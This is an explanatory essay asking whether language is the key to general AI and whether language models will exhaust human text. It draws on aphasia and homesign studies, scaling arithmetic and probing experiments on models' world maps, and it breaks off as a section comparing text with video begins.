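# Is language the key to general AI, and will language models run out of text?

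## What is being claimed about language, text and general AI?

A language model is a neural network that developers train mainly to predict the next piece of a text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all grew out of such models, and a single system can summarise a contract, write a computer program and talk through a medical diagnosis. One claim is that language made these systems general, so that something about words, as opposed to pictures, board games or robot arms, accounts for their breadth. Another is that people have written only so much good text, and developers will soon have used all of it. Together, these claims imply that the method behind today's best AI is about to run short of its main source of training data.

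General AI means a system able to do most of the intellectual tasks that people can do. Much of the evidence concerns weaker capabilities, which a system could have while still falling well short of general AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a government-backed survey of the field, uses the term "general-purpose AI" for software that learns from large amounts of data and can perform a variety of tasks. Its examples include image generators and a predictor of molecular structures. *Language and Thought* (Rothschild, 2025), a philosopher's essay on what AI reveals about minds, uses the term "domain-general reasoning" for reasonably good inferences that go beyond recall of the training text and cover many of the subjects people reason about, such as causes, numbers and other people's motives.

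### How a model learns from text

Rothschild uses the example "The quick brown fox jumped over the lazy". The model assigns a probability to every piece of text that might come next. The original continues with "dog", so the training program slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make "dog" more probable. It repeats this for trillions of pieces of text.

The pieces are tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, a study from the research organisation Epoch AI, put the average token at 0.8 of an English word, which makes a trillion tokens about 800 billion words. The adjustable numbers inside the model are its parameters, and large models have billions of them. Compute, in the sense that matters here, is the count of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that training takes. The blogger dynomight, in *First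 principles on AI scaling*, gives the usual approximation:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. A model with 100 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations.

Loss is the model's average error in predicting text it has not seen. For each token, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If that token is "dog", a model that gave it a 90% chance has a loss of about 0.1, and a model that gave it a 1% chance has a loss of about 4.6. Lower loss is better, but no model can reach zero because human writing is not fully predictable.

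Some words are much easier to predict than others. Lupyan et al. (2026), in *How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?*, point out that a model can learn that "morning" often follows "Good" with little more than a table of which word follows which. But the total at the foot of an invoice depends on the items above it, so a model that predicts the totals of invoices it has never seen must be doing something that amounts to addition. Lupyan et al. observe that when the model and its training text are both large enough, the model learns grammar, then how to infer what a speaker means beyond the literal words, and then how to do a huge range of practical tasks.

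Developers call this stage pretraining. It runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Post-training follows. Some of it is further training on chosen examples, and some is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and its scores determine how its parameters change.

### From test to source

For centuries people treated language as the proof of a mind. Descartes, whom Rothschild quotes, could imagine a machine that uttered words when touched, but not one that gave a fitting answer to whatever anyone said to it.

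In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) turned much the same idea into a test. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with hidden players and tries to work out who is who. Turing asked how often a machine taking the place of one player would fool the interrogator. He chose typed conversation because questions and answers could cover almost any field of human endeavour while leaving out looks and physical strength. His sample questions ask for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, a sum and a chess move. On this view, engineers can build an intelligent machine by any means, and language comes in at the end, as the test of whether they have succeeded.

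Lupyan et al. ask whether that picture is backward. They suggest that language could be a "key ingredient" in producing human-like intelligence, and their most striking evidence is how a general-purpose neural network changes after exposure to enough language.

The reversal is real, though Turing was less one-sided than it suggests. Near the end of his paper, he proposed building a simple machine with a mind like a child's and then educating it. Rewards and punishments alone would make a poor education, he thought, because they could not give the pupil more information than the number of rewards and punishments. So he wanted a second channel that used a language. As starting points, he suggested either an abstract activity such as chess, or the best sense organs money could buy together with lessons in English. Language models began with English but no sense organs. Turing came close to allowing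 for this when he wrote that Helen Keller's case showed education could proceed without the usual senses, as long as teacher and pupil could communicate in both directions.

### What "key ingredient" could mean

The phrase covers at least three different claims, and evidence for one of them can easily pass for evidence for another.

Language might be necessary for general intelligence. A system trained without language would refute this claim if it matched language-trained systems on non-linguistic versions of the same tasks. Lupyan et al. propose this comparison and predict that language-free systems will do well at the kinds of intelligence found in animals but struggle with analogy, a sophisticated grasp of other minds, and skills that have no bearing on survival. Rothschild reports that only systems with extensive language training reason well across domains "for now", and denies that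 this is simply because engineers built the other systems for narrow jobs. Still, the comparison is not yet fair, because rival systems have received far less money. Quartz described world models, which learn to simulate an environment, as a side bet beside the tens of billions going into language models.

Language might be sufficient for general AI, meaning that a powerful enough learner could reach it from text alone. This claim usually rests on the theory, described in The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal*, that a network trained on next-token prediction builds a model of the world that the text is about. Any ability that people have but a text-only model fails to acquire, however much text it gets, would count against the claim, and physical skill is the obvious candidate. Yang, Walker and colleagues (2024) note in *Position* that video captures information about the physical world that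 is difficult to express in language. Today's leading systems cannot show that language is sufficient, because they are no longer text-only. GPT-5, for example, also processes images and audio, and developers use a lot of reinforcement learning after pretraining.

The most modest reading is that language is the most efficient training material available, and that other material would work but take more compute. Rothschild points out that thirty seconds of very poor video takes about 2.5 megabytes to store, while the whole of *War and Peace* takes about 3. By the rule of thumb that Villalobos and colleagues use, a second of video corresponds to roughly 30 tokens of text, so the clip is equivalent to about 900 tokens, or two or three pages of the novel. Text leaves out nearly everything about a scene except what somebody thought worth mentioning, and that makes prediction tractable. Text also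 compares well with reward as a source of learning. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that reinforcement learning yields a relatively small amount of learning for each long attempt at a task, and Turing made a similar complaint. The efficiency reading would be wrong if some other material gave the same breadth of ability for the same compute.

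None of the three readings implies that general AI needs a particular amount of text. Language could be necessary for general intelligence even if a few hundred million words were plenty. People are evidence for this, since they take in orders of magnitude less text than language models do. So even if language is key, a separate argument is needed to show that AI will run out of text.

### The argument that joins the two claims

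It has four steps:

1. Language models got their general ability from predicting text.
2. More ability requires more text.
3. The supply of good human text is finite.
4. So progress will stall unless developers replace that text or make better use of it.

Each of these is an empirical claim, and each can fail while the others stand.

The claim about where general ability came from is truer of the past than of the present. Until recently, most gains came from bigger models and more data in pretraining. Since January 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer before they answer. Rothschild's draft of June 2025 still listed logic and mathematics among the notable limitations of language models, but in the same year systems trained to reason in explicit steps solved International Mathematical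 Olympiad problems at gold-medal level. This shift weakens the claim but doesn't refute it, because, as Lupyan et al. note, the supervised part of later training works only if the underlying text-trained model is large enough.

The claim that more ability requires more text combines two claims, which dynomight set out in 2023. The first is that more text lowers loss. This follows definitely from the fitted formulas known as scaling laws, which imply that no amount of compute would have let a model with GPT-3's training text match PaLM, a later Google model trained on more text. The second is that lower loss brings more intelligence. For this, dynomight had only three data points and begged readers not to trust the curve drawn through them. Loss also doesn't measure the quality of the text, so a model that predicts garbage very well gets a low loss on garbage. If careful selection matters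 more than volume, counting tokens may be the wrong way to measure the need for text.

Hardly anyone disputes that human text is finite. "We have but one internet," Sutskever said at the NeurIPS conference in 2024, and The Decoder reported that he compared training data to fossil fuel in the same talk. But a finite supply is a problem only if demand gets near it. Villalobos and colleagues projected that language models would use up the public stock of human text sometime between 2026 and 2032. If the usable stock is much larger than they estimated, or if developers stop enlarging their training sets, the third step would still be true, but no conclusion would follow from it.

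The word "unless" makes the conclusion conditional. Villalobos and colleagues expect investment in data written by models, other kinds of data and methods that learn more from each token, and they expect some of this to work, so they do not forecast a halt. Sutskever also thinks pretraining will run out of data, and he takes this as a reason to go back to research. He sees the fundamental problem as models generalising "dramatically worse than people". If he is right, the shortage is partly a result of how models learn, since a system that needed as little data as a person does would have had enough text long ago.

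### Why the two claims matter together

To predict what a text shortage would do, a forecaster needs to know both how much text is left and whether language is key to general AI. Language is key if general ability requires it, or if reaching general ability through language takes far fewer resources than any other route.

If language is key and text is scarce, video is a poor substitute, however abundant, and developers have to stretch the text they have or produce more. Yang and colleagues observed in 2024 that text and video were both abundant online and suited to this style of training, yet language models had changed a good deal in the real world while video generation had stayed mostly in entertainment. That is what one would expect if language were key, although they took it as a sign that video is under-used. How serious the shortage is depends on what "key" means. If language is necessary,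 no amount of video can make up for running out of text, but if it is only the most efficient training material, developers can switch to video and use more chips and electricity.

If language is the key to general AI and text is plentiful, the supply of data won't limit progress by scaling. That progress will then depend on compute and on whether anyone still wants to pay for it.

If language is not the key to general AI, a shortage of text is an inconvenience, and might even push developers towards something better. According to The Decoder's summary, *Beyond Language Modeling*, a paper by a team from Meta's FAIR laboratory and New York University, describes text as a lossy compression of reality and adds that good text is quickly running out. The team studied how to train models from scratch on several kinds of data, including text, so the work does not show that a system can do without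 language.

In the remaining case, language is not key and text is plentiful. Developers could spend years building models that each predict text better than the last and still not reach general AI. This is roughly what the AI researcher Yann LeCun fears. According to Quartz, he regards the scaling of language models as doomed, an objection that would hold even if the supply of text were infinite.

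## Does human thinking depend on language?

People are the only undisputed case of general intelligence, and nearly all of them learn a language as children. If human reasoning depends on language, then text is at least the right material to start training a machine on. If not, something else must explain why language models can do so many different things. Researchers can't remove language from a healthy person to test this, but they can study people who lost language to a stroke and deaf people who grew up without it. They can also scan people's brains to see which regions are active while they solve problems.

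*Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) makes the best-known recent argument that thinking does not depend on language. It reviews two decades of research and concludes that people use language to share thoughts produced outside the brain's language areas. Opposing views vary in strength. Some philosophers have held that all propositional thought requires language. Others hold that only certain kinds of thinking require it, that words merely make thinking faster and more accurate, or that children need language to develop abilities that adults can then use without it. Evidence that refutes the strongest of these claims can be consistent with the others.

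### Adults who lose language

Suppose a stroke leaves a man unable to form a sentence but still able to do long division. His case alone doesn't prove much, because division might be the easier task and need less of the brain intact. But if another patient talks fluently and can't divide, difficulty can't explain both cases, and the two abilities must rely at least partly on different brain mechanisms. Neuropsychologists call this pair of findings a double dissociation.

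Fedorenko and colleagues claim a double dissociation between language and thought, meaning that either can be impaired while the other is largely spared. Evidence that thought can survive the loss of language comes from people with severe aphasia, which is caused by brain damage. Varley and colleagues showed in 2005 that patients with severe grammatical difficulties could match healthy people on a range of numerical tasks. A year later, Apperly and colleagues found that one person with severely impaired grammar did as well as healthy people on false-belief problems. These involve predicting what somebody will do when she believes something untrue, such as where she will look for keys that someone else has moved. In other cases, people with severe aphasia solved logic problems, reasoned about causes and found their way around. Conversely, people with Down syndrome or Williams syndrome can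 have near-typical language along with an intellectual disability, and some brain injuries impair problem-solving but spare speech.

Brain imaging also suggests that much of human thinking does not depend on language. The language network, a set of connected areas in the left hemisphere, responds when a person listens, reads, watches sign language, speaks or writes. It responds more to sentences than to lists of unconnected words, and more to real words than to invented ones, so it seems to handle both grammar and meaning. Researchers locate this network in each volunteer, then test whether it responds to other tasks. In 2011, Fedorenko, Behr and Kanwisher found that addition, music and demanding tests of mental control did not engage it. Monti and colleagues had already found in 2009 that logical inference and language activated largely separate regions. Mathematics, logic and computer code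 draw instead on what neuroscientists call the multiple demand network, which responds to difficult tasks of many kinds. Working out what other people believe, an ability known as theory of mind, draws on another network.

The separation isn't complete. When Ivanova and colleagues showed healthy volunteers pictures of events, the language network responded, though less than it did to sentences describing the same events. Yet people with aphasia did as well as healthy people on a wordless test of the same kind of understanding. A brain region can therefore be active during a task that doesn't need it, so studies of patients are better evidence of whether thinking requires language than scans are. For example, one person who can do algebra without usable grammar is enough to refute the claim that algebra requires grammar.

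The other part of the argument is about how languages are designed. Common words tend to be short, and speakers of different languages tend to keep related words close together in a sentence, which makes sentences easier to produce and understand. Most words also have several meanings. This ambiguity would be a nuisance in a language used only for reasoning, but it saves effort in conversation, because context usually makes the intended meaning clear. These features are good evidence that the need to communicate has shaped language, but weaker evidence about thought, because language could have been shaped by communication and still be useful for thinking.

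### What aphasia and interference do to reasoning

Lupyan et al. think Fedorenko and colleagues draw too strong a conclusion, and they cite clinical evidence of their own. Much of it comes from groups of patients, whereas Fedorenko and colleagues often rely on striking individual cases.

*Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* (Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues, 2015) analysed the test scores of 60 people who had each had a single stroke in the left hemisphere, 37 of whom had aphasia. In one test, they put jumbled drawings in order to tell a story. In another, which takes less reasoning, they pointed to what was missing from a drawing. On the story test, people with aphasia scored 34.8% on average and the others 60.8%. On the missing-part test, the averages were 49.0% and 68.5%. After adjustment for age, education, time since the stroke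 and the size of the injury, only the difference on the story test was statistically significant. The two groups did about equally well at matching faces.

The contrast between the two picture tests is less sharp than this suggests. The raw gap was 26 points on the story test and almost 20 on the missing-parts test. By the tests' own norms, more of the people with aphasia were significantly impaired at spotting missing parts (18.9%) than at ordering stories (13.5%). Their injuries were, on average, more than four times as large as the comparison group's. Adjusting for size helps, but two injuries of equal size can damage different regions. Fedorenko and colleagues expect some patients to lose both language and reasoning simply because the areas involved lie close together.

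A card-sorting test gave a stronger result. The person must work out an unstated sorting rule after hearing only "correct" or "incorrect", and notice when the examiner changes it. Among 81 stroke patients, those with aphasia completed an average of 2.6 of the 6 possible sorts, compared with 4.4 for those without. The result held after accounting for injury size. Scores rose with the patients' ability to understand speech but had no significant relation to how fluently they spoke. The review *Inner Speech* describes a similar result among 107 stroke patients. Those with aphasia did worse on visual puzzles, particularly ones about how shapes related to one another.

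These averages are consistent with the individual cases, because reasoning can suffer in most people with aphasia and still survive in some whose aphasia is severe. Adults might find language useful for reasoning without needing it, or large strokes might tend to damage both systems. Group averages aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

Experiments on healthy people avoid the problem of brain damage. Volunteers repeat nonsense syllables while they work on a reasoning problem, which makes it hard to talk themselves through it. Baldo and colleagues report that this often disrupts performance and that tapping a rhythm disrupts it much less, though they also cite contrary results. According to Lupyan et al., verbal interference makes people worse at learning rules and at attending to a single feature of an object. People with aphasia have similar trouble seeing that cherries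 and bricks are similar in colour. People also learn a category more easily when it has a name.

Fedorenko and colleagues respond that some of these effects can't be confidently attributed to the language network. They have a point, because repeating syllables involves planning speech movements, which they place in a separate brain area. The experiments show that healthy adults often use inner speech and do better with it, but not that an adult deprived of it would be unable to learn the rule.

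### Growing up without language

Stroke patients had decades of language before they lost it, so studying them can't show whether children need language to develop an ability. To test that, researchers have to study people who never had much language.

Some deaf Nicaraguans grow up in hearing families with no access to a sign language. They invent their own gestures, known as homesign, which their relatives understand only in part. Gagne and Coppola (2017), in *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, compared four homesigners aged 26 to 35 with six deaf users of Nicaraguan Sign Language and up to eight hearing Spanish speakers with very little schooling. In one task, the experimenter held up a card with a different picture on each side and asked what each of them could see. Everyone got this right. The homesigners also did as well as the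 others at judging how an object looked from another angle and at remembering what a photograph showed after the scene had changed. They did worse at false-belief tasks, even though these were designed to demand little language.

The participants were adults, although Lupyan et al. cite the finding as evidence about deaf children. Their age makes the finding more striking, since some thirty years of watching other people had not closed the gap. Schooling is unlikely to explain the difference from the Spanish speakers, who averaged 0.4 years of it, compared with 0.5 for the homesigners. Still, four people is a tiny sample, and not everyone in the comparison groups passed.

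Baldo and colleagues also describe a deaf woman, "Chelsea", who had no exposure to language until she received hearing aids at 32. She learned many words but very little grammar. Over the next nine years, she repeatedly scored average or better at spotting missing parts of pictures, but always scored in the impaired range at arranging pictures into a story. On visual puzzles, she solved every item that required completing a pattern, but only 20% of those that required reasoning about relations. She had no brain injury that would explain these differences, but she had no formal education before 32. Baldo and colleagues argue that a lack of schooling would have lowered all her scores, but school may train some of these skills more than others.

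Hyde et al. (2017) found a different mix of abilities in a 13-year-old deaf child who had received little language since late infancy. The child handled exact numbers well and could navigate by the shape of a space or by a landmark, but did very poorly when a task required combining the two. Yet Baldo and colleagues recount that when researchers gave a similar task to five adults with aphasia, the adults managed it. The researchers concluded that language helps with such tasks but isn't critical.

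So people who grew up with little language struggled to combine spatial cues and to understand false beliefs, while people who lost language later could still do both. We would expect this if language helps people develop these abilities but isn't needed to use them later. Lupyan et al. draw that conclusion about theory of mind, and suggest that people learn what others are thinking mostly because others tell them.

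Fedorenko and colleagues do not deny that language deprivation harms children, but they stress that deprived children can still learn mathematics, reason about relations and follow chains of causes, though some of these abilities come late. They also cite evidence that in young children the language network is already distinct from the reasoning networks. But the evidence for language-selective areas starts at about age four, when children have usually had years of conversation. The researchers say it is an open question what those areas do earlier.

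The harder objection is that language is also a child's main source of information. A deaf child whose parents can't sign misses explanations, stories and arguments, and a hearing child kept from all of these might fall behind too. Poor results could therefore come from missed lessons, even if words themselves do nothing for thought. The role of number words is easier to study, because it is fairly clear how they might help.

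### What a number word does

Spaepen, Coppola and colleagues (2011) studied homesigners' grasp of quantity in *Number without a language model*. (The "language model" in the title is an existing language for a child to copy, not an AI.) Earlier work had shown that adults from two Amazonian peoples, the Pirahã and the Mundurukú, could reproduce a set of objects exactly only if it had about four or fewer. Their languages lack words for large exact numbers, but their cultures also differ from numerate ones in many other ways, so the missing words might not explain the limit.

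Nicaraguan homesigners live among people who count. According to TIME's *Study*, the researchers tested four of them over three trips between 2006 and 2010. Spaepen told the radio station KUNC that the homesigners held jobs and used money, and that they were fine up to three but started "to fall apart" after that (*Without Language, Large Numbers Don't Add Up*, 2011). Their answers for larger sets were close but not exact. Pitt et al. (2022) describe the same pattern in all three groups.

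*Delayed First Language Exposure Negatively Impacts Representation of Small Quantities* reviews research showing that infants, monkeys, fish and horses can keep track of up to about three objects without words. However, the study itself, of deaf and hard-of-hearing children, reports that late access to language impairs the representation of even these small quantities. For larger sets, people who cannot count have to approximate. A herder who cannot count can tell that roughly the usual number of goats has come home, while one who can count pairs each goat with a word in a fixed list and knows that a goat is missing if the last word is "eighteen" when it was "nineteen" that morning.

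This illustrates both mechanisms that Lupyan et al. propose. The first is compactness. The word "nineteen" stands for an exact quantity, so a person can remember it, compare it and pass it on without keeping nineteen goats in view. The second is inheritance. Every child in a counting culture learns, with the rest of the language, a system of number words that hardly anyone could invent. In New Scientist's *Without language, numbers make no sense*, the psychologist Michael Frank notes that children learn to recite the list well before they understand that "four" means exactly four. Lupyan et al. see a vocabulary as thousands of such ready-made abstractions, each much easier to learn than to reinvent.

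It is less clear that the abstraction has to be a word. Fedorenko and colleagues point out that the numeral "9" is also a symbol, and that arithmetic does not activate the language network or disappear in severe aphasia. Spaepen suspected that the count list was the crucial part, and *The counting principle makes number words unique* likewise attributes the exactness of number words to counting. The homesigners may have lacked a counting system, which most people happen to learn as words. This hardly matters for AI, because text contains number words, numerals and many worked sums.

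### What separate brain networks leave open

Lupyan et al. respond to the scans by arguing that as people become expert in a language, the handling of its sounds and grammar becomes specialised, and so will look separate in a scanner. That doesn't mean the rest of the mind developed without help from language. Similarly, a cook who learned from recipe books can later make dinner without looking at them.

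They offer vision as a parallel. Nobody thinks seeing is a linguistic process, yet hearing a word can make people notice an object they would otherwise have missed, and spoken language activates the primary visual cortex. This shows that systems with separate networks can still influence each other, but not that language makes new kinds of thought possible. The evidence for that stronger claim comes from homesigners, Chelsea and a few other unusual people, so it is suggestive but limited.

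The two camps disagree less than their papers' titles imply. Lupyan et al. say that learning the abstractions a language contains helps people form better internal models of the world, whatever medium those models are in. They do not claim that people think in English or Spanish. Fedorenko and colleagues accept that words and other symbols can make some tasks easier, and they doubt that humans would have succeeded as a species without the culture that language allowed them to accumulate. The camps still disagree about whether learning a word lets an individual represent something new or conveys knowledge that the individual could have represented anyway.

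### World models before words

Tenenbaum (2026), an MIT cognitive scientist who builds mathematical models of human reasoning, takes a middle position in *Language Is Not All You Need*. In his account, intelligence begins with a model of the world, which a creature uses to judge its current situation and predict the results of its actions. It then picks the action with the best expected balance of rewards and drawbacks. Mice do this without language and with brains about a thousand times smaller than a human's, and infants do it before they can talk. He thinks brains have this capacity from the start, and that it partly explains why children learn language so quickly.

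On his view, people use language to plan over long periods, recombine pieces of old world models, and imagine situations that nobody has ever been in, as well as to communicate thoughts they already have. Children learn faster once they can read what earlier generations worked out. This account fits the evidence from language deprivation fairly well. The homesigners hold jobs and get along with their neighbours, as expected if world models develop before language, but they lack some of the tools that other people acquire with words.

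Tenenbaum would use a language model to translate sentences into small probabilistic programs, which describe possible situations and how likely each one is, and leave the reasoning to those programs. He doubts that training ever larger models on ever more data is the best route to human-like intelligence, though he calls it a bet worth making for anyone with a trillion dollars. He admits that his own approach is much less developed. In his account, evolution and childhood produce world models first and language second. A network trained on text might acquire them in another order, or fail to acquire them, and his account of children doesn't show which.

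### From brains to language models

Benjamin Riley, the founder of Cognitive Resonance, draws a much stronger conclusion. In a November 2025 essay for The Verge, he used the work of Fedorenko and colleagues to argue that the AI industry had mistaken language for intelligence. He reasons that human thinking is largely independent of language and that language models "emulate the communicative function of language", not the separate process of thinking, so more data centres will not make them intelligent (Landymore, *Large Language Models Will Never Be Intelligent, Expert Says*). Some neuroscientists say similar things. Nancy Kanwisher of MIT, one of the researchers behind the 2011 scans, calls the models "language processors" in Scientific American's *Building Intelligent Machines Helps Us Learn How Our Brain Works* and says we shouldn't expect them to think.

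This argument assumes that a system trained on language can learn only what the brain's language network does, which brain scans can't establish. The pseudonymous blogger rollofthedice2 made this point in *The Larger Language Mistake*, a reply to Riley. Fedorenko and colleagues write that language "reflects" human thought, and a reflection has to share some structure with what it reflects. Two processes can occur in different parts of the brain even if the product of one carries a great deal of information about the other.

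When a mathematician works out a proof, her multiple demand network does most of the reasoning and her language network turns it into sentences, but the written proof still contains the steps. A neural network that has to predict the next line of many such proofs will do better if it learns how one step follows from another. It has no separate reasoning system, so whatever reasoning it needs must develop in the same network that handles the grammar. The name "language model" describes the training material and doesn't imply that the finished system corresponds to one region of a human brain.

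Riley also observed that a person without language can still think and fall in love, while a language model without language is nothing. But rollofthedice2 answered that a brain without neural activity is nothing either. This reply seems right, since what a system is made from doesn't determine what it can do.

The reply also has limits. Even if text carries traces of reasoning, a model trained to predict text may not recover that reasoning, or may recover only part of it. Riley mentioned tacit knowledge, such as how to ride a bicycle, and rollofthedice2 answered that a detailed enough description would let a reader infer what riding involves. Perhaps it would, but many people who understand what riding involves still can't do it. The blogger also reports that the model Claude read a parody paper in which "chicken" replaces every content word, and concluded that the original was almost certainly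 about compressing images or video. This is weak evidence, because the parody is famous and Claude may have met discussions of it in training.

Riley later made the more modest claim that scaling up linguistic data would not be enough to deliver "omniscient robots". He may well be right, but if so, the reason is something missing from text or from the way models learn, and the location of the language network has little to do with either.

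Even if Fedorenko and colleagues were wrong and all human reasoning depended on inner speech, it wouldn't follow that text was enough to produce a general intelligence, because people who think in words also have eyes, hands and years of trial and error. Studies of people are more useful as a guide to where a text-trained system might be strong or weak. Such a system seems most likely to struggle with things that mice and infants do without words and that people rarely write down. Text may be better at teaching it to reason about exact numbers, relations between things and other people's beliefs, since people who grow up without language seem to have the most trouble with these.

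## Did AI systems become general because they were trained on language?

Training a network to predict the totals of invoices rewards it for learning to add, and the same argument applies far beyond arithmetic. The next line of a divorce lawyer's letter depends on the law, the couple's savings and how angry the client is, so a network that represents some of those things will predict it better than one that doesn't. Sutskever made this argument in a 2023 interview quoted in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*. He said that a network trained this way learns "more and more aspects of the world", including people's hopes and motivations. Lupyan et al. paraphrase a social media post making the same point, that the model does whatever it takes to predict the next token.

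This would also explain the breadth of language models. A network trained to predict chess moves only needs to learn chess, but one trained to predict text needs to learn about many subjects, because people write about nearly everything they think about.

### The argument from the limit

*The Limit of Language Models*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, claims that models trained to predict humanity's text converge, in the limit, on general intelligence well beyond the human kind. Its premise is that modelling is transitive. Language is a rough model of the world, so whatever models language also models the world. For example, "dogs are mammals" appears more often than "dogs are reptiles" because dogs are mammals. A lot of text also consists of measurements, such as log files, timestamps and experimental records. To predict those perfectly, a system would need to learn the processes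 that generated the numbers, including ones that no human writer understood, so its ability would not be limited to that of the best writer in its training text.

The transitivity premise is weaker than it looks. A model trained on text inherits the text's omissions, and people leave out a great deal when they write. The essay accepts that most tacit knowledge has probably never been written down, that the same text might be compatible with several different universes, and that a real model's data and design limit what it can learn. These concessions matter a lot because "in the limit" means that prediction error has fallen as low as it can go, and developers, who have finite text and a finite budget, stop long before that.

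*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves that, in simple worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules, a model that always predicts exactly which tokens could come next has recovered the rules. It also shows that a model can be almost perfect at this and have recovered none of them. In the paper's example, two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that ignores the board and picks columns at random will still choose a legal move more than 99% of the time, because the columns rarely fill up until late in the game.

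So a language model could predict text very well and still have learned very little about the world, even if the limit argument is correct. We need experiments to find out what real networks have learned.

### What networks learn about the world from text

In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) asked three GPT models to rate how similar pairs of sensations were, then compared the ratings with people's. The models received only written descriptions, such as the hex code #FF0000 for a colour. Each prompt also included three human ratings as examples. The correlation with human ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement, reached 0.92 for musical pitch, 0.89 for loudness and for colour, 0.57 for spoken consonants, 0.54 for taste and 0.42 for the timbre of instruments. The models rated notes an octave apart as especially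 similar, as Western listeners do.

Some of these results are less impressive than they sound, because a hex code already states how much red, green and blue a colour contains, and music textbooks explain octaves. The correlations were highest for sensations with convenient physical scales and lowest for timbre, which lacks one. Still, the results show that writing preserves quite a lot of information about human perception. GPT-4 had also trained on images, but its advantage over the older models was about as large for pitch as for colour, so Marjieh and colleagues attribute the advantage to better training on text.

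*Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) compared models' and people's ratings of how strongly words relate to each sense. Larger models came closer to human ratings, but even the best model differed from people more than people differed from one another.

A model might produce good ratings without any organised picture of the world. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for such a picture inside Llama 2, a family of models from Meta. They fed in the names of almost 40,000 places around the world, recorded the network's internal activity, and fitted a simple linear formula, called a probe, to turn this activity into a latitude and longitude. When tested on places not used to fit it, the probe for the largest model accounted for 91% of the variation in location worldwide, 86% in the United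 States, and only 36% in New York City.

A probe can mislead because it also learns from the answers researchers give it. If Llama 2 stored only which country each place was in, the probe could learn where each country lies and still score well. Gurnee and Tegmark tested for this by leaving out whole countries when they fitted the probe. The average error rose from 0.07 to 0.16, on a scale where random guessing gives 0.5. The probe tended to put the missing countries in roughly the right direction but the wrong place. When they left out whole boroughs of New York, the error reached 0.43, close to guessing. So the network seems to have learned a decent map of the places people write about most, but very little about where, for example, Brooklyn's schools are in relation to each other. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) uses the same data and describes curved structures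 for time and place inside the smallest Llama 2 model.

### The taxi that got lost

Learning how a world changes with each move is harder than learning a static world map. Vafa and colleagues built their main experiment to test whether networks can learn such changes. They used a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections to generate turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides, then trained networks from scratch to predict the next turn. The networks saw an origin, a destination and moves such as "N" or "SW", but not the map.

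The networks did very well by ordinary standards. Nearly all their turns were legal, and 97% of the routes from the network trained on shortest paths were the shortest possible. But when two routes reach the same corner with the same destination ahead, a network should allow the same onward journeys after both. On a test of this, where a perfect map would score 1, the network trained on shortest paths scored 0.10, and another trained on random wandering scored 0.50. When Vafa and colleagues drew the street plan implied by the random-wandering network's routes, it contained streets at impossible angles and flyovers that don't exist.

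The flaws had practical effects. Forcing a detour on 1% of turns cut the shortest-path network's share of valid rides from 99% to about two-thirds, and at 10% almost none were valid. The wandering network handled detours much better, breaking down only when they replaced most of its turns. It completed about half its rides even when the worst possible detours replaced 75% of turns. Vafa and colleagues also tested commercial language models on puzzles about who sits where. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored 0.21 on a test of whether it treated equivalent sets of clues as equivalent.

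For two years this was among the best evidence that a model can predict well despite having a muddled picture of the world. Then Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found a good map in the wandering network's internal activity. From this activity, they could identify 99.6% of the intersections with at least 90% accuracy. They also checked that the network used this information by altering the activity to indicate a neighbouring corner. The network then chose the correct move for that corner in 93% of 200 test scenes, compared with 8% when they substituted a random corner.

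Beckmann and colleagues think the network fails because it loses track of its location. It stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns in only 1,600 numbers. Long rides that are still far from their destination were very rare in training. On these rides, the signal for the current corner weakens, and the pattern for another corner can overwhelm it. The network may then choose a move that is legal at that other corner but illegal at the current one. When they artificially boosted the correct signal, the success rate on detours rose from 63% to 72%, and the score for treating equivalent routes alike rose from 0.52 to 0.69. Many failures remained, so I would call their account a good partial explanation.

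Their result also doesn't extend to the other networks. In the one trained on shortest paths, they could identify only 12.7% of intersections to the same standard. The network with the faithful map was trained on aimless driving, which covers the streets much more evenly than purposeful driving does. Vafa and colleagues had similarly found that a network trained on randomly generated games of the board game Othello grouped equivalent positions well, while one trained on championship games did not.

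That is a possible problem for the prediction argument, because human writing is more like championship play. People write for a purpose and leave out what they expect readers to know. If the toy experiments carry over to language, which nobody has shown, a network trained on an enormous collection of text could still have gaps in its picture of ordinary things.

Physics gives another example of prediction without understanding. Kepler could predict the planets' paths, but Newton found the law of gravity that explains them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on simulated orbits until it could predict planets' paths in solar systems it had never seen. They then gave it a little extra training on the forces acting on the planets. A network that had learned something like Newton's law should have learned these forces easily. Instead,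 the forces it produced fitted a nonsensical law, which was different for each sample of solar systems. To explain why gravity failed to emerge, *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) emphasizes the network's inductive biases, its built-in tendency to prefer some patterns over others.

None of these taxi rides, board games or orbits involves language. Networks of the same general design as a language model can find hidden structure in many kinds of sequence, though they can also miss it in many. Words are therefore not uniquely suited to prediction, and if language is special, it is because of what people have put into it.

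### Why text worked before video

Video is the obvious alternative to text as training data. In *Language Models in Plato's Cave*, Levine (2025) asks why video models had lagged behind language models, even though they learn to predict frames much as language models learn to predict words. Levine is a roboticist at Berkeley and co-founded the company Physical Intelligence, so he has good reason to want machines to learn from the physical world.

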